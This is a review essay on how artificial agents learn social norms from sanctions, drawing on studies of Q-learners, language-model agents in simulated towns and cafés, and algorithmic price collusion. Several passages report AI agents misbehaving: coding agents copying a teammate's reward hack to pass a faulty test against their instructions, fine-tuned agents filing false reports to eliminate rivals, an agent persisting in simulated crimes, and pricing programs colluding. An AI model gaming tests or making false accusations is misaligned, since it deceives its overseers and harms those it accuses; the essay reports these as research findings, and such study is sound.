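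*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) shows, in a series of experiments with American participants, that the enforcer's motive can have a similar effect. In the basic game, one player receives $20 and either keeps it all or gives half to a second player. A third player, the punisher, can then take away $5 or $10 of the first player's money. About 58% of first players shared when the game had no punisher and about 59% when the punisher was unpaid, but only about 49% shared when they knew the punisher would earn a bonus for punishing.

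Ordinary incentives don't explain the drop in sharing. In a version with repeated rounds, paid punishers punished 72% of the players who kept everything and 23% of those who shared. Unpaid punishers punished 51% and 8%. Keeping the money raised the risk of punishment by 49 percentage points with paid punishers and by 43 with unpaid ones, so a learner that tracked only its losses should have shared slightly more when the punisher was paid. Instead, players shared less from their first round with a paid punisher, before any paid punisher had punished them.

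Alam and Rai then made the feedback perfect by having a computer take $10 from everyone who kept the money and nothing from anyone who shared. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but the gap between the paid and unpaid conditions did not close. The disadvantage of paid punishers almost disappeared when the rules changed and participants learned that the punisher could take money only from someone who had kept everything. That rule made clear what the punishment was for and removed the fear of losing money after a fair offer. Alam and Rai say they can't yet tell how much each contributed.

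These results suggest a different reading of some earlier simulations. Köster and colleagues' berry eaters collected 35 points for hitting a marked agent, and Fagundes and colleagues' enforcers got their income from fines. This made no difference to the artificial agents they punished, which did not represent the punishers' motives. A human newcomer might well have concluded that the punishers were acting for profit.

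A newcomer also can't assume that unpaid punishers are defending a norm. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested whether people punish to maintain group norms or to get more out of their own exchanges. Wherever the two theories' predictions differed, participants' behaviour matched the second theory. A grower who fines a trespassing neighbour, for example, may only be teaching that neighbour to treat him better.

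### Compliance after the fines stop

Once the growers stop collecting the fine, an agent that saw it as a price has every reason to go back into the field, but an agent that has internalised the norm, and so treats compliance as an end in itself, may stay out. Andrighetto and colleagues (2010) built internalisation into EMIL-I-A (the "EMIL Internalizer Agent"), an extended version of EMIL-A.

An EMIL-I-A agent starts out as a calculator. It knows that the norm exists and that others punish violators, and it keeps an estimate of how likely punishment is. If the estimate is at or below 30%, it breaks the norm. The agent internalises the norm once two conditions hold:

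- The norm's salience has risen above a threshold.
- The agent has weighed up the costs and benefits a set number of times and reached the same answer each time.

From then on, the agent complies with the norm without weighing costs and benefits. It keeps updating the norm's salience, though, and if salience drops far enough, it starts weighing costs and benefits again.

To test this, Andrighetto and colleagues mixed these internalisers with Q-learners. Each population had 100 agents, including ten "educators" who held the norm from the start and sent messages about it. In one experiment, agents could punish defectors only until step 600, and the internalisers took about that long to internalise the norm. Once punishment ended, the Q-learners began to defect. Cooperation remained stable in populations with many internalisers but broke down in those with few, where the internalisers went back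 to calculating.

This follows from the weights. An internaliser that complies adds 0.99 to its own sum at every step, as much as a sanction would add. Each of the other 99 agents adds 0.33 to that sum by complying or subtracts 0.66 by defecting unpunished. Leaving messages aside, the norm loses salience once more than 34 of those 99 defect. An EMIL-I-A agent can therefore keep complying without punishment, but only while enough of the others comply. Köster and colleagues' agents were more steadfast in one way, since they avoided the taboo berries even when alone, but they had no means of noticing that a taboo had lapsed.

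Such persistence can also be a fault. Andrighetto and colleagues found that a population should ideally include some agents who defect when they can get away with it. If every agent is an internaliser, they get no sign that a norm has died out and go on obeying it.

### An agent that kept offending

Language-model agents can read, so a sanction can come with a written reason. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where giving the reason was not enough to change the main offender's behaviour. The town's ten agents, all running the same Grok model, could work, talk and vote. They could also punch, intimidate and rob each other, and burn down buildings. In the third of the paper's four studies, any victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in town, and the system sanctioned the offender as soon as it had proved the report.

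Over ten runs of two simulated days each, one agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. After eight sanctions, the agent committed no further crime, but seven of those sanctions came so close to the end of a run that there was hardly time for one.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute Anchor's response to the sanctions to its written profile, which told it to "manufacture productive conflict". In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict and not as a cost. The sanctions did not change the goal its prompt had given it. This explanation is simpler than supposing that Anchor failed to see the sanctions as sanctions.

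The expected penalty for intimidation was also smaller than the gain. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Since victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, the expected loss was about 69 points when a signed record of every action supplied the proof, and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. To make intimidation unprofitable, agents would have had to report more than 38% of cases with the signed record, and about 78% with witnesses. A planner that understood the norm perfectly and cared only about points would have done what Anchor did, so Anchor's persistence is weak evidence about whether it had recognised the norm.

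The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the runs that relied on witnesses and 11 in the runs with the signed record. But the prompts also differed, and agents in the signed-record runs read that a reported crime is always proven, so the warning may have deterred them as much as the proof did.

In the same ten runs, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them. To the reporter, this retaliation looks much like a sanction, because another agent promptly harms it for something it did. A newcomer that tracked only its own losses might conclude that the town forbids reporting crimes.

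### False reports

A sanction that follows a false report can mislead the agent that receives it. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' fourth study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform and judged the reports. In some runs, the experimenters programmed this host to cheat. It upheld all 55 false reports that its own side filed, so innocent agents received sanctions for intimidation. It also let its own agents commit 71 crimes and upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed.

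What an innocent agent could learn from such a sanction depends on how it learns. A Q-learner would lower the value of whatever it had just been doing, such as working a shift, and so start avoiding something nobody had forbidden. An agent that read the charge would correctly learn that the town has a rule against intimidation, even though it had not broken that rule. If it then watched the host's agents, it would see them intimidating others without being punished, which counts against the rule on the salience meter. When each organisation instead checked a shared record for itself, none of the same 55 false reports succeeded. All three authors helped design that record system, but they registered the study in advance and published the data.

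Unlike the host, whose lies were scripted, agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* made up false reports on their own. The researchers had fine-tuned half of the agents in each population on bad advice or insecure code, which are unrelated to reporting. Under the simplest scheme, any report removed its target at once. When the agents competed to sell products on social media or to win users for a chatbot, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against rivals, and the scheme removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones. A removal was therefore very weak evidence that the agent had broken a norm.

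In a third setting, where agents fished from a shared lake, the same fine-tuned models reported mostly accurately. Overfishing harms everyone on the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offenders. In the other two settings, it gains by removing any competitor, guilty or not. Sanctions based on reports are therefore good evidence of a norm when the violation harms the accuser, but poor evidence when the accuser benefits from the sanction itself. Shared harm does not guarantee accurate reports, however. Agents whose prompts told them to win at all costs made so many false reports that fishing collapsed within three rounds.

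The paper's best remedy keeps a reliability score for each reporter. Everyone begins at 2/3, and after v accurate and f false reports, the basic version of the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

An agent could exploit this by mixing in an accurate report now and then. With one accurate report and two false ones, it would still score 0.5. The improved version counts each further false report more heavily, so the first counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on. With k = 3, the same agent's score drops to 3/13, or about 0.23. Once its score is low, its accusations no longer trigger an investigation by themselves.

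The paper scores each scheme on how well it separates violators from other agents, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. In the chatbot setting with fine-tuned agents, the simplest scheme scored 1.10. Checking each report with a small language model raised this to 1.89, and adding the improved reliability score raised it to 2.39. In the social media setting, the same three schemes scored 1.33, 1.89 and 2.76.

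A newcomer in the orchard could try something similar and trust the growers whose past accusations were accurate, but it would first have to learn the norms in some other way to tell which accusations those were. The language model that checks the reports in these experiments works from a written list of the norms, which the newcomer doesn't have.

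## Can language-model agents learn unfamiliar norms from sanctions?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. To turn one into an agent, a program repeatedly describes the situation to the model and carries out the action the model writes in reply. In the orchard, such an agent could guess from the start that other people's fields are off limits, because its training text contains many accounts of trespassing. But if the growers also insist that everybody leave by the north gate, the agent would have to learn that norm from them, because nothing in its training text would reveal it.

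### Where the agent keeps a norm

A language-model agent can hold a norm in its weights, its prompt, a memory or a separate module. A norm in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is implicit, and the agent carries it into every group it joins. A designer can also write a norm such as "leave by the north gate" in the prompt, the text the model receives before each reply. That norm is explicit, and the designer can change it by editing one sentence.

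A memory is a record of past events that the program copies into the prompt, such as "Step 12: I left by the south gate and lost 2 points". The model has to infer the norm from this evidence. A normative module is an extra component, often a second language model, that reads the record and corrects what the agent is about to say or do. Most modules also write down the norm they infer.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested what language models had already learned about norms in training. Their 30 stories covered five familiar norms, such as keeping one's place in a line, with six versions for each norm. In some versions, a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In others, a character broke it and got silence, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last version, someone also punished the bystanders who had failed to object. Five models, including GPT-4o, answered eight questions about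 each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone scolded the violator.

The models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly when they read the stories, and 83.58% when they saw them as four-panel comic strips. The stories with punished bystanders were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75%. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the test shows little about how any model would handle an unfamiliar norm. A model that already knows people shouldn't jump queues can easily tell why a bystander is shouting, whereas the newcomer in the orchard has to infer the norm from the shouting.

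### A written store of norms

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, gave language-model agents an explicit store for norms, in an architecture called CRSEC. Each entry has five parts:

- the norm in ordinary words, such as "no smoking indoors"
- its importance, from 1 to 100
- its type, which is "descriptive" for what most people do and "injunctive" for what people ought to do
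- a switch for whether the norm is active
- a switch for whether it is valid

When an agent hears or sees something that suggests a norm, it stores the norm as an inactive entry. The language model then checks that the entry matches the conversation or thought it came from, that it doesn't duplicate a stored norm, that its type is right, and that it doesn't conflict with a norm already in force. An entry that passes all four checks becomes active, and the program then includes it in the prompt when the agent plans its day and chooses its actions. Because of the last check, when two norms conflict, the agent keeps the one it adopted first.

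Ren and colleagues placed ten language-model agents in Smallville, a simulated town, for two simulated days. Three of them were "norm entrepreneurs", who started with their own norms and tried to spread them. Another agent, Carlos, was a habitual smoker and started smoking in the café at 9 a.m. A customer told him that smoking was harmful, and he put out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he was smoking again, and an entrepreneur told him that the café strictly prohibited it. By 9:17 he had stored the ban as an active norm. The next day he followed it and reminded another agent who was breaking it.

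In all five runs, every agent had adopted the norms against indoor smoking and noise by the end of the second day. But the agents learned these norms by being told them, and both norms were certainly in the training data of the underlying models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No one punished Carlos beyond talking to him, and Ren and colleagues leave sanctions to future work. The importance scores were of little use because the model scored most norms between 80 and 100.

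### Fifty arbitrary norms

To find out whether a model can learn a norm it has never met, Li and colleagues made the norms in NormGym arbitrary, like the silly rules in the berry game. The 50 norms belong to four families:

- **Access** norms say where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure** norms say how or when to act, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
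- **Coordination** norms prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- **Allocation** norms divide up a shared resource. One seats agents in orange, green and blue shirts in separate parts of the room.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café laid out on a grid. At each step it sees a picture of the room and a list of positions, chooses a move, and writes its best guess at the norm with a confidence between 0 and 1. Its memory covers the last ten steps. After step 200, the newcomer can no longer revise its guess, and the program copies the final version into the prompt for six test runs, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar building such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that an agent taking the shortest route would always break the norm. A run counts as a "joint success" only if the newcomer completes both of its goals, usually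 reaching a place and then leaving, without breaking the norm.

This newcomer has several advantages over the one in the orchard. Its prompt states that a social norm may apply, that a red cross marks a violation, and that its job is to work out the norm. It also has a strong incentive to comply. Each goal earns 10 points and a violation deducts 20, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

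| Agent | Joint success in the café | In a new building |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Better of two reinforcement learners | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. The task itself was easy for the strong models. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the café but often broke the norm while doing so.

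The human figure is only partly comparable because Li and colleagues report just the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random half of the set. The researchers wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, and did not measure average performance.

Claude Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol overall only because it did better on coordination norms, which involve queues. It succeeded in 66.7% of runs with these norms, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the other three families of norms combined, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, with about 55% compared with 50%. The overall score therefore hides large differences in which norms each model can learn.

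The reinforcement learners practiced each norm for a million steps instead of 200, and they mostly learned to keep still, like a newcomer to the orchard who avoids every fine by standing at the gate all day. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler of the two learners completed every goal in the café, but only 6.7% of its runs were free of violations. With the penalties, its joint success rose only to 8.0%, and it completed 10.7% of its goals. It waited on 55.4% of its steps, and in about a fifth of its runs it did nothing but wait.

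### Learning from other agents' mistakes

In NormGym, most of the evidence a newcomer can learn from comes from other agents. Several of them move at every step, and the newcomer sees a cross over any that break the norm. To find out which events helped the newcomer guess the norm, Li and colleagues had a language model rate its guess after every step, from 1 for an unrelated rule to 7 for the right one. Guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after others complied. With the stronger models, accuracy rose quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off well short of perfect, although the newcomers kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties.

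In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96 it observed other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it revised this belief only when it received a penalty itself at step 96. NormGym marks every violation with a cross, so a single unmarked move was enough to refute the rule. The prompt did not guarantee that other agents' violations would always be marked, but even if the group had overlooked nine in ten, the chance of missing 173 in a row would be about one in 80 million. A Bayesian newcomer like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's would have abandoned the rule much earlier.

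The prompts may have contributed to this neglect of others. The written memory noted each step at which the newcomer had received a penalty, and kept up to five of those steps after they left the ten-step window. Other agents' penalties appeared only as crosses in the picture for that step. The memory also listed where the other agents had been, so a model could have reconstructed what they did, but its own mistakes were much easier to look up. A fairer comparison would record everybody's penalties in the same way. Human participants mostly reported learning from watching others, or from both others and their own mistakes.

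The models also tended to infer rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in its final guess, and 43% of its rules were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a compulsory exit route and some areas to keep clear. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer had the same weakness. Joint success doesn't penalise extra rules, since an agent that obeys a few of them can still finish its task without a violation.

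### Training the skill

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on examples of a particular task. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. One version of the model practised picking the norm from a list, another choosing a permitted move, and a third judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. A fourth practised both choosing moves and judging them.

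Each version improved at what it had practised, even on the held-out norms. Accuracy at picking the norm rose from 16.6% to 47.0%, and accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But the gains nearly disappeared when the models had to learn a held-out norm from experience in the café. The untrained model never achieved joint success. The version trained to choose and judge did so in 7 of 51 runs (13.7%), and no other version exceeded 3.9%.

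After training, the models still barely revised their guesses when they watched others. Judging a move is useful for enforcing a norm, but in the café the agent must also notice which moves are informative, remember them, and change its guess. Li and colleagues trained only this small model, and a larger one might transfer the practice better.

### Silence as a sanction

A red cross is an unusually clear sanction. People often show disapproval by going quiet, and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses this sanction in a test. Two language-model agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions over several rounds and share their reasoning. A newcomer, run by the small model Gemma-3 4B, joins them and answers more accurately when it can read what they write. If the newcomer's last message broke the group's norm, both agents reply only "No response."

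The 48 norms concern the wording of messages. Some require an arrow or a light-bulb emoji, or a reply of under 30 words. Others require invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more over a run's 50 questions.

A newcomer can learn much less from silence than from a cross. Silence could mean that the others are busy, have nothing to add or have stopped working, none of which would be a sanction. Even if the newcomer takes the silence for a sanction, it knows only that something was wrong with its message, and the fault could be in the length, the layout or any of perhaps a hundred words.

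With only a record of its last ten discussions, the newcomer still rarely followed the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues used a much stronger Claude Sonnet model in that role. They then added a normative module that rewrote each message before the newcomer sent it, and compared four designs.

| Module | How it works | What its instructions reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to resemble past transcripts | That the message should match the group's patterns |
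| Infer + Edit | States the norm, then edits the message to fit it | That agents give unhelpful replies to anyone who breaks the norm |
| Contrastive | Compares the group's messages with the newcomer's rejected ones, states the norm, then edits | That breaking the norm leads to exclusion, and that it may involve required words or symbols |
| Theory of Mind | Guesses what each agent believes the norm to be, combines the guesses, then edits | That the norm concerns surface features such as symbols and formatting |

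Wynn and colleagues conclude that an agent needs an explicit normative component to learn such norms. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. The newcomer with only a memory had no hint that a norm existed, just an instruction to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others avoided it. Every module, by contrast, had instructions that pointed towards the answer. A fairer test of the architecture would give the memory-only newcomer the same hints.

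Direct Edit, the only module that never states a norm, performed best on average. Messages it edited followed the norm about 61% of the time. For Infer + Edit, which has to put the norm into words first, the rate ranged from 6% with Qwen3 8B as its language model to 63% with Gemma 4 31B. A wrong description makes every later edit worse, whereas a module that imitates transcripts can reproduce the right feature without identifying it.

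The modules followed norms that required one small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61% of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. Some failures on the exact-count norms are probably errors of execution, since a module may have learned that a word must appear exactly twice and still miscount.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

A module that succeeds by imitation should also imitate habits that don't matter. Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual members of the group their own habits, such as always including a star or the invented word "velmish". Nobody enforced these habits, so a newcomer that ignored them still got its answers.

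The modules copied the irrelevant habits anyway. In general, the better a module followed the norm, the more of these habits it picked up, and many modules copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions "over-imitation". In the orchard, if one grower wore a straw hat and another whistled, such a newcomer would do both.

In one run, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind module's description of the norm correctly required the lightning symbol, but it also required the star and the words "side" and "velmish", which were habits rather than part of the norm. The description also gave the symbols separate uses, with lightning to mark paragraphs and stars for lesser points in lists.

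Direct Edit's over-imitation is hard to count as a mistake, because it was instructed to match the group's patterns. Over-imitation by the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules is stronger evidence of a mistake, because both had access to messages the group had refused to answer and were instructed to look for what separated members from the newcomer. They copied fewer habits than Infer + Edit, but still copied many.

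Young children over-imitate too, partly because they take an adult's odd actions to be norms. Wynn and colleagues cite research by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers copied pointless actions more selectively when copying had a downside. To see whether the modules would do the same, Wynn's team limited each message to 200 words and gave the other agents wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the limit, so a sensible newcomer would skip the sonnet but still follow the norm.

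Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both fell by more than half under every design. Wynn and colleagues infer that the modules kept copying, because the falls were largest where over-imitation had previously been greatest. This evidence is indirect, since a module might also perform worse because the transcripts it reads are full of sonnets and checklists. In either case, the modules did not use the limit to work out which behaviour the group cared about.

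### Why a similar test came out better

Li and colleagues ran a related test with a milder result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, which forbade a particular door. Li and colleagues write that it never mistook the habit for the norm, but they come close to saying that it did when they describe one failure in more detail. In that case, the model read the pauses as a sign of queueing and giving way, and missed the forbidden door.

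Several differences between the tests favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. It is a much stronger model than those in Wynn and colleagues' modules, and Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered. The sanctions were also far more informative. A cross appears immediately over an agent that makes the forbidden move, so if a newcomer moves twice in a row and gets no cross, that shows at once that pausing is optional, whereas "No response." doesn't show which part of the newcomer's message caused it.

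The two tests also count different things. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a habit. Joint success in NormGym doesn't measure copying, because an agent that copies the habit of pausing after every move may arrive late but break no norm. Copying the others' choice of door would have hurt the newcomer's performance more, but in those runs its instructions named the door it had to use, which gave it a good reason not to copy them. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have copied more than its score shows.

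NormGym's test was harder in one respect, because every other agent shared the habit. In Wynn and colleagues' group, a newcomer could have noticed that one member never wrote "velmish" and still got replies. An experiment that gave the same model both kinds of sanction, among agents with the same habits, would show how much of the difference comes from the sanctions.

### Copying a violation that the group rejected

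Agents may also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. From the start, the prompt told every agent not to tailor its code to the tests, and to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. The experiments varied what agents saw their teammates do.

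Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 4% cheated when the record showed only honest work, but 94% cheated once it showed that an automatic check had marked a teammate's cheat "accepted". The label thus affected the agents' behavior more than the rule against cheating in their instructions did.

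Disapproval reduced the copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating teammate had been penalised. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. The agents that still copied had read both the rule and the report of the penalty.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated. It is less clear how much of this cheating the rejected examples caused, because in an earlier experiment 33% of team members cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone's work. They apparently did so because of a sentence in their instructions about the system accepting code that passes the visible tests. When a single agent read that sentence, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who saw an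 empty record without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may work as permission because it shows what the group tolerates, and this is supported by the fact that changing only the label had a large effect. A cheat also supplies a method, since it is the only visible code that passes the faulty test. An agent that copies a rejected cheat may know that the group forbids it but have stronger reasons to use it, like Anchor, who kept committing crimes in the simulated town after dozens of sanctions.

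The copying stayed mostly within a single conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. The influence was in the text of the first agent's conversation, and little of it passed into the notes.

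A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating more than rejection did, provided it came early. When the record carried no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the Claude Opus 5 in NormGym, never cheated. When it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models therefore differ greatly in how readily they follow a group's bad example. Claude Opus 5.5 only had to follow a rule stated in its prompt, so the result does not show that it would do better at inferring a hidden norm.

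## Can a group have a norm that none of its agents represents?

Suppose the growers also sell their apples at a roadside market, all for 2 coins a bag. Whenever one charges less, the others cut their prices too, and over the next few days everyone gradually returns to 2 coins. No grower has ever said or thought that undercutting is wrong. They behave as if they had a norm, but none of them could tell the newcomer what it is. Whether they have one depends on how we define a norm.

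### Norms as beliefs

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that a group cannot have a norm that none of its agents represents. On this cognitive view, which Conte and Andrighetto share, a norm works only through minds that recognise it as a norm. The EMIL-A architecture implements this view, since its agents must form a normative belief before they can comply.

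Castelfranchi's best argument is about an old man on a bus who believes he has a right to a seat that another passenger is using. If she gets up because the bus has reached her stop, he gets the seat, but she hasn't acknowledged his right. Nor has she if she gives it up out of pity or for two dollars. He owes her gratitude if she gives it up out of pity, but nothing if she gives it up because he has a right to it. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so only her reasons can account for the different social consequences.

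The passenger doesn't need to know what the norm is for. A child who brushes his teeth because his mother insists may know nothing about decay. But he must take the instruction as binding. A Q-learner that avoids a field after several fines doesn't meet this condition, and neither do the apple sellers. Castelfranchi finds it paradoxical that humans use punishment to teach one another to obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment.

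### Norms as maintained regularities

Researchers can't ask a chimpanzee about its beliefs. Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *In search of animal normativity*, therefore look for a "normative regularity", which they define as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained if individuals keep to it because of how others react when they do or don't.

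Anagnou and Salge extend this approach to machines. They argue that looking for human-like norm psychology can reveal only the norms that such a psychology produces, and that machines may produce others. They would detect a norm from behaviour before investigating the mechanism behind it.

They break social maintenance into three conditions. Agents can affect one another, each agent has a stake (something it acts as if it cares about), and others can improve or damage that stake. They also require that the behaviour could have been otherwise. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had shown that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, so groups that start out alike can end up enforcing different customs. The definition leads to three tests:

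1. **Regularity.** Check whether the agents' behaviour becomes more alike. If the growers' prices stay as scattered as ever, there is nothing to explain.
2. **Social maintenance.** Remove the agents' means of affecting one another's stakes and see whether the regularity disappears. If growers still walk round a field after the fines stop, the reason may be mud. They may also have internalised a norm, so a regularity that survives still counts if the same community maintained it earlier.
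3. **Multiple equilibria.** Run the system many times from similar conditions and see whether it settles on different behaviours. If it always ends up in the same place, Anagnou and Salge call the regularity "social scaffolding". Other agents keep it going, but the structure of their interaction fixes the outcome.

### A race and a price

The trading firms that raced to send signals between Chicago and New York pass the first two tests. They all became faster, and none of them would have paid for speed without rivals. They fail the third because firms in every market with continuous trading race towards the fastest speed technology allows. A market of slow firms wouldn't last, since the others couldn't punish the first firm to invest in speed. The economist Eric Budish and colleagues, whose analysis Anagnou and Salge use, argue that replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions would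 end the race. The outcome therefore depends on the market's design and not on anything the firms have settled among themselves.

Anagnou and Salge contrast the race with price-setting programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms, each run by a Q-learner that chose one of 15 prices each period. Each program stored only the last pair of prices, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. In nearly all of 1,000 sessions, their behaviour eventually became stable.

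The programs' profits averaged 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut lost more than it gained.

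The programs pass the first test because their prices settle. Calvano and colleagues also ran something close to the second test by training programs with no memory, which cannot punish an earlier price cut. These programs earned only slightly more than the coarse grid of prices would produce by itself. On the third test, the outcome varied widely between sessions. Both programs settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions, and the rest ended in unequal prices, repeating cycles or both.

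Anagnou and Salge conclude that artificial agents can differ in their customs as human groups do. But neither program stores a rule against undercutting. Each program's table contains only estimates of future profit, so if the high prices are a norm, no agent represents it.

### Do the programs really punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and examined the trained programs with learning switched off. They found the same drop and recovery after an undercut. But in 960 pairs, when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner also responded with a cut. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance.

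The programs also did badly against a partner that actually punished. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote an opponent that kept its price high until the first undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it, and they never restored cooperation. The researchers built two punishment rules by hand in tables of the same size, so the programs' tables could have held one.

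*Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper, calls collusion "genuine" when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and "spurious" when the algorithms merely fail to find a profitable undercut. The pairs show some of each. A single-period undercut lost money in 92% of them. However, the programs had stopped experimenting and never found the best long-term plan against the partner's fixed strategy, which would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average.

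This weakens the case that the prices pass the second test. Training the programs without memory shows whether high prices would form without punishment, but not whether punishment keeps them high afterwards. Two trained programs with learning switched off would keep charging their usual prices even if someone deleted all their responses to undercutting, because neither ever undercuts. Their pricing would therefore count as a norm only if punishment had maintained it during training, which the researchers dispute.

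The answer may also depend on the algorithm. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied newer algorithms that can choose any price instead of one from a grid. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable. When punishments did not support the high prices, a profitable deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

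Whatever keeps prices high is a property of the pair of programs. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit score fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before the programs began to adapt. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a similar test with learning turned off, and a comparable score for prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They describe this collusion as a convention that the pair keeps rather than a strategy that either agent has.

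### Two cases with language models

Anagnou and Salge also apply their definition to two published experiments. In the first, by Zhu and colleagues, a language model that can answer a question correctly by itself often switches to a wrong answer after reading that several other participants all gave it. This behaviour is regular, but nobody maintains it, because the other participants are only text in the prompt and can't react to the model.

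Anagnou and Salge call the model's conformity an "emulated regularity". People conform partly because others may judge them, and the model learned this pattern from their writing. It acts as if it had a stake in agreeing with the group. In a later experiment by Bito and colleagues, five of six models conformed more in situations such as a vote by name than in ones such as a secret ballot, which supports the idea that this apparent stake is partly social. Anagnou and Salge expect that real norms could develop from such tendencies if the models could reward and punish one another.

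The second case is a naming game by Ashery and colleagues. Two agents from a population of 24 meet at random, and each picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The population settles on one name, which varies between runs, so Anagnou and Salge count the result as a norm. They add that the game reveals little about what language models care about, because the experimenters supplied the points.

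Flint and colleagues then found that the result depends on population size. Agents usually have a slight preference for one word, and interaction can amplify it. Above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call a behaviour normative if a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. They call a pattern conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, and generic if it holds among strangers and not just within a family. In the orchard, trespass would be forbidden because growers follow precedent in scolding trespassers they have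 never met.

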